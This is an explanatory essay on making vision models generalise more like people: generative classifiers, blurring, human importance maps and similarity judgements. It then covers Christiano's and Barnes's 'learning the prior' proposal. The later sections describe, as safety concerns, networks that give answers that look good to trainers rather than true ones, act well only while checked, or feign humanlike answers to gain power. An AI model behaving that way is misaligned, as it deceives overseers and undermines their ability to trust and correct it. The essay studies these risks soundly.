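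Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, made classifiers out of three models that generate pictures from text. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model remove the noise again, once with the description "a bad photo of a cat", once with "a bad photo of a dog", and so on. The label whose reconstruction came closest to the original won:

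answer = the label y with the smallest average of w · ‖x − x̂(y)‖²

Here x is the picture, x̂(y) is the reconstruction for label y, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The third model, Parti, gives the probability of a picture directly. The researchers tested all three on the 17 sets of altered pictures from the 2021 comparison of people and networks.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
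|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Individual people had shape biases between 92% and 99%, so all three generative classifiers were in the human range. They also handled some ambiguous pictures as people do. When the researchers asked for a duck or a rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing, the generative models put the animal where people see it. But all three were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they also had trouble generating them. The method is too slow for practical use because it needs at least one reconstruction for every possible label.

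The last row of the table comes from an attempt to explain the high shape bias. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used to train diffusion models hides fine texture, so they added similar noise to the training images of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose to 78%, most of the way to the human score on cue-conflict images, which supports their explanation. However, the network also became less accurate, and its errors became less like people's.

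### The same score from a blurred picture

The generative models also differed from most discriminative ones in size, training data and use of language. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed a simpler difference. The pictures for Imagen had been shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does.

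Wolff and colleagues therefore blurred the test pictures for a discriminative network, a large version of OpenCLIP, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the human average. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31 and closer to the 0.43 between two people. Its accuracy on altered pictures fell from 78% to 72%, which matches human accuracy. Shrinking the pictures to Imagen's size had nearly the same effect. When tested on blurred pictures, ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% without the special training that had brought ResNet-50 to 78%.

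Part of the rise in error consistency could be arithmetic, because a difference in accuracy limits kappa. But on these averages, the limit before the blur would have been about 0.84, far above either score. The researchers suggest that the blur imitates human eyesight, which is much less sensitive to fine detail at the short exposures used in these experiments. When they filtered the pictures according to published measurements of that sensitivity, error consistency was again about 0.37.

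The blur from shrinking pictures accounts well for Imagen's results, but less obviously for those of the other two generative models. Stable Diffusion received pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti 256 by 256, so neither lost detail through shrinking, yet both had a shape bias above 90%. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture before working on it, which may remove some texture. Still, the blur explains the result that had seemed most significant, which was that only Imagen made errors more like people's than the best discriminative networks did.

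Wolff and colleagues also calculated that a network's error consistency with people on these tests can be at most 0.67, and that reaching this maximum requires an accuracy of 67%. A network that makes no errors has an error consistency of zero, so past a certain point, networks that become more accurate than people also become less like them on this measure.

### Part labelling, part modelling

Neither of these studies changed the objective alone. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026) does so with networks that can serve as both kinds of classifier. Such a network computes a score for each label as usual. With the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, it gives label k the probability

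P(label k | picture) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s)

and treats the sum Σ exp(s) as a measure of how plausible the picture itself is. Suppose a picture gets a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then 0.88. If the scores were 8 and 6, it would still be 0.88, but the picture would count as about 150 times as plausible. Ordinary training cares only about the difference between the scores, so it leaves their overall level free, and the generative part of the training makes use of that freedom.

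Training maximises a mixture of the two objectives:

α · r · G + (1 − α) · D

D is the average log-probability of the correct labels given the pictures, and G is the average log-probability of the pictures. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, where only labelling counts, to 1, where only modelling the pictures counts. The factor r scales G's pull on the network's weights to match D's. If G pulled with a strength of 100 and D with a strength of 2, even a small α would let G dominate without r. The researchers would set r to 2/100, so that at α = 0.3 the pulls are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the pictures and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for the labels.

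They trained networks at 11 values of α with the same architecture and data, and compared them with people in six ways.

| Comparison with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a photograph matter (ClickMe) | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Errors on distorted pictures | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Which of two distorted patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
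| How people's answers to ambiguous pictures are spread over the labels | 0.8 |

Neither the purely generative network (α = 1) nor the purely discriminative one was best on any test. The generative network failed the tests that require naming an object because it had never learned any labels. The comparisons of gloss and distorted patches are more informative because they do not require naming. An earlier study had found that a generative network matched people's judgements of gloss better than a discriminative one. But when the architecture was held constant, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture did best.

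Shape bias kept rising with α, to about 70% in the best mixed networks. The best value of α was still intermediate, apparently because the researchers judged closeness to people by accuracy and shape bias together. They could also raise a trained network's shape bias by slightly adjusting a cue-conflict image before classification to make it more plausible according to the network's own model. This worked for α of 0.3 and above but had practically no effect at α = 0, so generative training had given the networks some bias towards coherent shapes.

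The experiment shows that changing only the objective makes a difference. But the mixed networks' errors were still less like people's than those of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from far more data. Since the best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, no single mixture reproduces human vision. The researchers suggest that tasks about categories need more labelling and tasks about the picture itself need more modelling, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

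### Showing a network where people look

The most direct approach is to train on what people report. Fel and colleagues used the ClickMe maps, on which players had marked the useful parts of a photograph, to add a second goal to ordinary training. Their "neural harmonizer" minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · Σ ‖z(N)⁺ − z(H)⁺‖ + λ₂ · Σ θ²

N is the network's map and H is the players' map. The function z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the plus sign means only the above-average areas count. The first sum runs over several versions of the maps, from fine to coarse, so the loss is somewhat lower when the network's map highlights roughly the right place. The last term keeps the weights θ small. For photographs without a players' map, only the classification loss applied.

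The researchers trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with the players' maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks improved similarly, while a third agreed much better with the maps but was hardly more accurate. The networks also agreed more with maps from the earlier game in which both players were people, so they had not merely learned the peculiarities of ClickMe.

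A map of the image regions that players mark can exclude some classification rules but not others. If players mark a cat's face, training on the map discourages reliance on the carpet, but the map does not show whether they had the ears or the fur in mind.

### Teaching a network what people find alike

Odd-one-out judgements convey something different, namely which things people group together. They are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a small set of them to train a "teacher" network, which then produced as many artificial judgements as they needed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in Nature in November 2025. The method, called AligNet, has four steps:

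1. Take a large network trained on pictures and text, and learn a linear transformation of its internal numbers that reproduces people's judgements about 1,854 objects, including how unsure people are.
2. Use the transformed numbers to sort the ImageNet photographs into broad groups.
3. Draw sets of three photographs, two from one group and one from another, and record how probable the teacher considers each possible odd one out.
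4. Train other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Probabilities carry more information than choices alone. Suppose the teacher gives cat and dog a similarity of 3, and gives car a similarity of 1 to each of them. The probability that the car is the odd one out is then e³ / (e³ + e + e) = 0.79. A student network has to learn this probability as well as the answer "car".

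The teacher agreed with people's choices 61.7% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%. The students were then tested on new judgements from 473 people. They improved most on comparisons between very different things, where they matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% after. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On these broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from near zero to about 0.5.

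An ordinary vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, lizards were closer to other animals. The networks also became more accurate when the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of a category. On a collection of natural photographs that commonly mislead classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

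However, someone who groups a lizard with a fish is using knowledge about animals, which is not quite the same as a visual prior, such as the expectation that shape decides an object's category. The method gives a network part of the system of concepts that people learn over years, but it does not specify which visible property should decide whether something is a lizard.

### A higher score or a different assumption?

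Blurring the test pictures is the clearest example of raising a network's score without giving it a new assumption. The weights don't change, so neither does the network's bias toward certain rules, and the score returns to its old value when the blur is removed. In people, the eye does the filtering, which counts as inductive bias under the broad definition because it helps determine which rule they settle on. But being unable to see a texture is different from seeing it and expecting it not to matter, as people do when they see the fur on cats and still consider a hairless cat a cat.

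The other methods change the networks themselves, so they are more fairly judged by whether the change carries over to tests they were not designed for. Lu and colleagues used pictures of scenes whose parts together form a large hidden shape, which people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. With the developmental training that favoured shape, the figure was 36.2%. This is evidence of a more general change, although the network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

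Training on importance maps also carried over to a different test. When Fel and colleagues showed the harmonised vision transformer partly hidden animals, its accuracy rose with the visible area much as people's did, and faster than the ordinary vision transformer's. The training did not require this, because the maps show where the useful parts of an image are but not how much of them is enough to recognise the object.

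Muttenthaler and colleagues came closest to testing a prior directly. They gave a simple classifier one labelled picture per category. Almost any rule fits so few examples, so the result depends mainly on the assumptions already in the network. The networks trained on similarity judgements did better in 32 of 40 cases, and one became 2.7 times as accurate on pet photographs. Their new assumptions evidently suit the categories that people use, but the test does not establish that people make the same assumptions, because it did not separate ears from fur or animals from backgrounds.

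A stricter test would be to teach these networks new categories in which shape and another cue both predict the label, as Malhotra and colleagues did with people. In the closest existing result, even their network with earlier training on shape relied on another cue when it predicted the label more reliably. A preference acquired in training may therefore last only until new training data favor a different cue.

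The methods that reduce accuracy mostly withhold useful detail, as blurring does, or penalise its use, as adversarial training does. Importance maps and similarity judgements add information that the labels lack, and in most of the reported tests they made networks more accurate.

They also bring in the views of particular people. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgements contain errors and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so a perfect match would not always be desirable. Tsimane' adults, for instance, showed less preference for shape than adults in the United States. A network trained to share the American preference would be less like the Tsimane', and its designers would have chosen which group it resembled when they decided whom to ask.

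## Learning the human prior where people cannot supply labels

Importance maps and similarity judgements are useful because people can recognise a cat in a photograph. For other questions, such as what will happen in ten years, nobody can supply the labels or check the answers. In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to give a learner the human prior in these cases. He regarded the prior that networks already have as a safety problem.

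### Questions whose answers nobody can check

In two blog posts, "Learning the prior" and "Better priors as a safety problem", Christiano argues that when a network is trained on one kind of question and used on another, its answers depend on an implicit prior. This prior might favour the rule with the smallest weights, or the one the optimiser finds most easily. Christiano calls the prior strange because neither preference resembles what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data.

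*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, explains why this could be dangerous. A network might learn to give the true answer, or the answer that looks best to the people who train it. People can only train it on questions whose answers they can check, and on those questions the two rules mostly agree. Giving the answer that looks best may well be the simpler rule, because it involves only things that people can verify.

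Beth Barnes, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, added on the podcast AXRP (2021) that mistakes in the training data favour the second rule, which predicts what people will accept. Suppose people got ten answers wrong in a predictable way. With the 5% allowance for errors used in earlier examples, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.05 under the truthful rule and 0.95 under the second. The ten answers together multiply the odds in favour of the second rule by 19¹⁰, or about six trillion.

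Christiano also worried that a learner with a poor prior might find a better one by itself. He imagines a programming language in which every character has to be typed ten times. A program that takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language would take 10,000 in this one. If an interpreter for the ordinary language is 100 characters long before the repetition, it would take 1,000 characters to write, and the program would then add only another 1,000. A learner that prefers short programs would therefore choose the version with the interpreter, which takes 2,000 characters in total. In a powerful AI system, the part acting as the interpreter might reason and have its own goals, and it might predict well only while people are checking. Christiano thought it unclear how serious any of this would be in practice.

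### Huskies on snow

Barnes explained the proposal with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf" fits the training labels, and so does "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the lower half". The second rule is a shortcut that fails for huskies on grass. People who know what dogs are would reject it even if they had never seen a husky, because they expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog.

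An earlier experiment produced a real shortcut of this kind, with the animals reversed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, using features from one of Google's image networks. All the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to cause this error, so the experiment shows that a classifier can learn such a rule, but not how often this happens.

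People decide that snow should not count. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that computer-vision researchers commonly treat the foreground as relevant and the background as irrelevant, and often call a correlation spurious when a model relies on something its developers consider irrelevant. Huskies probably appear on snow more often than greyhounds, so a learner that ignores the background loses a little information but learns a rule that also works when the dog is on grass.

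### From instructions to labels

Barnes calls the procedure imitative generalisation. In its simplest form, the learner searches for written instructions, Z, that a person could use to label the pictures:

1. Propose some instructions Z, such as a description of each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible Z is before they look at any labelled pictures. This gives Prior(Z).
3. Show people a training picture x and ask how probable its label y would be if Z were true. This gives P(y | x, Z).
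4. Repeat this for other instructions and keep the Z with the highest total score.
5. Give the winning Z to people and have them label a random sample of the new pictures.
6. Train a network on those labels and use it for the rest of the new pictures.

The score in step 4 is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the training pictures. This is Bayes' rule written with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Because the sum treats each picture separately, nobody has to study the whole training set, which might contain billions of examples.

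Asking people about every picture under every possible Z would still take far too long. Networks therefore learn to predict both kinds of judgement from samples, and people judge new samples as the search moves to different instructions. People find it easier to say which of two instructions is more plausible than to give a probability, so the networks can learn from comparisons.

The procedure is meant for data that are too extensive or too complicated for people to study themselves. Barnes admits that the dog example is unrealistic, since the labellers could study the training photographs or use a guide to dog breeds. Christiano's main example is forecasting, where the training data are about the past and the new questions are about the future. Z might then be a few pages of background assumptions, ways of extrapolating trends, and numerical estimates, such as that each person with a new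 disease infects two to three others.

A developer could instead ask a network to explain its forecasts and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes objects that nothing would force the explanation to match the network's actual reasoning. In her procedure, people make the predictions using Z, so instructions that sound sensible but leave out something important get a low score.

### How much a plausible description is worth

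Suppose people give the wolf-like description a prior of 0.2 and the snow rule a prior of 0.0001, and that someone using either one gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 training photographs. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Instructions | log Prior(Z) | Sum over 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | −1.6 | −5.1 | −6.7 |
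| Many white pixels in the lower half | −9.2 | −5.1 | −14.3 |

The wolf-like description is favored by 7.6, or odds of 2,000 to 1. These odds are just the ratio of the two priors, as in the earlier example with ears and fur. People then label a husky on grass "husky", and the final network learns from that label.

The result may not hold if the sensible description is harder to apply. Snow is easy to spot, but a person who has read only one sentence about huskies may confuse them with other wolf-like breeds. If the description gives the correct labels a probability of only 0.90, each photograph favours the snow rule by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the snow rule is ahead after 141 photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the snow rule scores −60.5 and the description scores −107.0.

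A better description can reverse this. Suppose a description that also covers the ears, tail and markings has a prior of 0.1 and gives each correct label a probability of 0.96. Its score on 1,000 photographs is −43.1, which is higher than both of the others. The human prior therefore protects against the snow rule only if the search finds a sensible description that fits the data about as well, and the more data there are, the closer the fit has to be.

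### A network still does the labelling

One reader objected that the last network has the same strange prior as any other, so the proposal only moves the problem. Christiano replied that this prior matters when the new pictures differ from the training pictures, and in step 6 they no longer do. People using Z have already handled the change from snow to grass. They can label as many randomly chosen new pictures as they like, and the network has to imitate them only on other pictures from the same source.

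Christiano accepted that this guarantees good answers only on average. Suppose people check 1,000 answers and the network then gives 10,000 more. If each answer has a random 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous, there is a 90% chance that the check will find no disasters and a 63% chance of at least one afterwards. He thinks rare failures need a separate solution. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that in practice the checked and unchecked questions never come from exactly the same source, since a network might, for example, be able to detect that time has passed.

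Christiano also acknowledged that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The final network learns from human labels, as ordinary image classifiers do, so it could still recognise huskies by a faint pattern. The proposal therefore addresses a different problem from the one Ilyas and colleagues raised. It uses the human prior to choose between rules that people can state, but does not make a network rely on the same visual features as people.

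### Instructions too long to judge

Finding good instructions may be much harder than training a network, because an optimiser can calculate which way to move each weight but not how to change a sentence. Barnes suggests that people could propose and revise descriptions while a network learns to imitate how they search. If the whole procedure is much slower or less accurate than ordinary training, developers have little reason to use it.

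Some visual knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes expects that people learn to recognise a dog breed much more easily from examples than from a description, and that recording everything an image network has learned would take an extremely long text. Diagrams might help people recognise breeds, but it is less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

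Very long instructions are also hard to judge as a whole. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the probability that all are true is 37%. If each is 99% likely to be true, the probability is about 1 in 23,000. Real statements are not independent, so people would have to know how they depend on one another, and nobody can keep track of more than a few at once.

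*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that judging statements in pairs is not enough. In both rows of the table, each statement is true half the time and any two are true together a quarter of the time.

| Three statements about the roll | Probability that all three are true |
|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 0 |

The probabilities of single statements and pairs are not enough to tell a consistent set of beliefs from a contradictory one. The review discusses a 2022 post by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger about whether judgements of small groups of statements could still be good enough. They hoped to find out when such judgements mislead and how large a safety margin would then be needed.

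### Notes on the inside of a network

Barnes's alternative is to make Z a network with written notes on its parts. The notes might label one unit as a detector of dogs' ears and another as a detector of fluffy coats. A person could then see whether the answer "husky" depends on ears, coat and tail, and would be suspicious if it depended only on a snow detector. The notes could be wrong. Labeling the snow detector "husky detector" would produce no errors on the training photographs, so the only protection is that people find the resulting structure implausible.

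This version can leave simple visual steps, such as finding edges, to the network. But it also allows the Z "copy whatever this large network says", which fits the training data as well as the network does but is useless because it gives people nothing to judge. On AXRP, Barnes said that people would have to assign this Z a low prior, and that some more informative Z would have to beat it. She did not think anyone yet had a version of the proposal that would work.

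About a year after his original posts, Christiano wrote that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. The proposal would then depend on interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses whether to give up on the proposal and work on interpretability directly, but does not settle the question.

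There seem to be few, if any, experiments with the full procedure. The closest tests apply human judgement to a network after training. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on a language model that had learned to predict people's professions from short biographies. In the training set, gender predicted the profession as well as any information about the job did. The researchers broke down the model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret. Some responded to terms from medicine or academia, while others responded only to the word "he" or to female names. A person decides which features are unrelated to the profession, and the method removes them.

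*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that removing features in this way made a classifier depend less on gender. However, its researchers chose the features by measuring their effect on a balanced dataset, in which gender was not correlated with profession. The result therefore supports the removal step but does not test human judgement. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), people picked out the gender-related features by hand, and the paper's new method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

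SHIFT solves a text version of the husky problem because it can reject a rule that is consistent with the labels. It is more limited than Christiano's proposal, since a person can remove a bad feature but cannot add a good one that the network never learned. The person also has to understand the features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that the method was hard to apply to the model's individual neurons because they could not be interpreted directly. The faint patterns in image classifiers would probably cause the same difficulty, because a person who cannot see what a feature responds to cannot judge whether it is relevant to huskies.

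### Whether the prior has to be human

Shah, who summarised Christiano's posts in a newsletter, suggested that the proposal might be unnecessary, because the methods researchers already need to stop a network from pursuing goals of its own might also remove the dangers of a bad prior. He also doubted that the proposal would be sufficient. It gives a network an incentive to generalise as people do, but a power-seeking network could give humanlike answers just as a means of gaining power.

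In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) uses image classifiers to question whether strange AI motives are dangerous in themselves. Despite adversarial examples, these classifiers may be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures somewhat unlike those they were trained on. A cat classifier doesn't have to agree with people about every possible picture, as long as it gets enough cats right. Carlsmith argues that an AI system with strange motives could similarly be safe if it reliably refused to act against people in the situations it actually faced.

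This is more reassuring in some situations than in others. Without labelled X-rays from Indiana, nobody could have known how much worse the pneumonia networks would do there. Christiano is concerned with questions for which there are no such labels. Carlsmith accepts part of this concern, writing that the less human a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.
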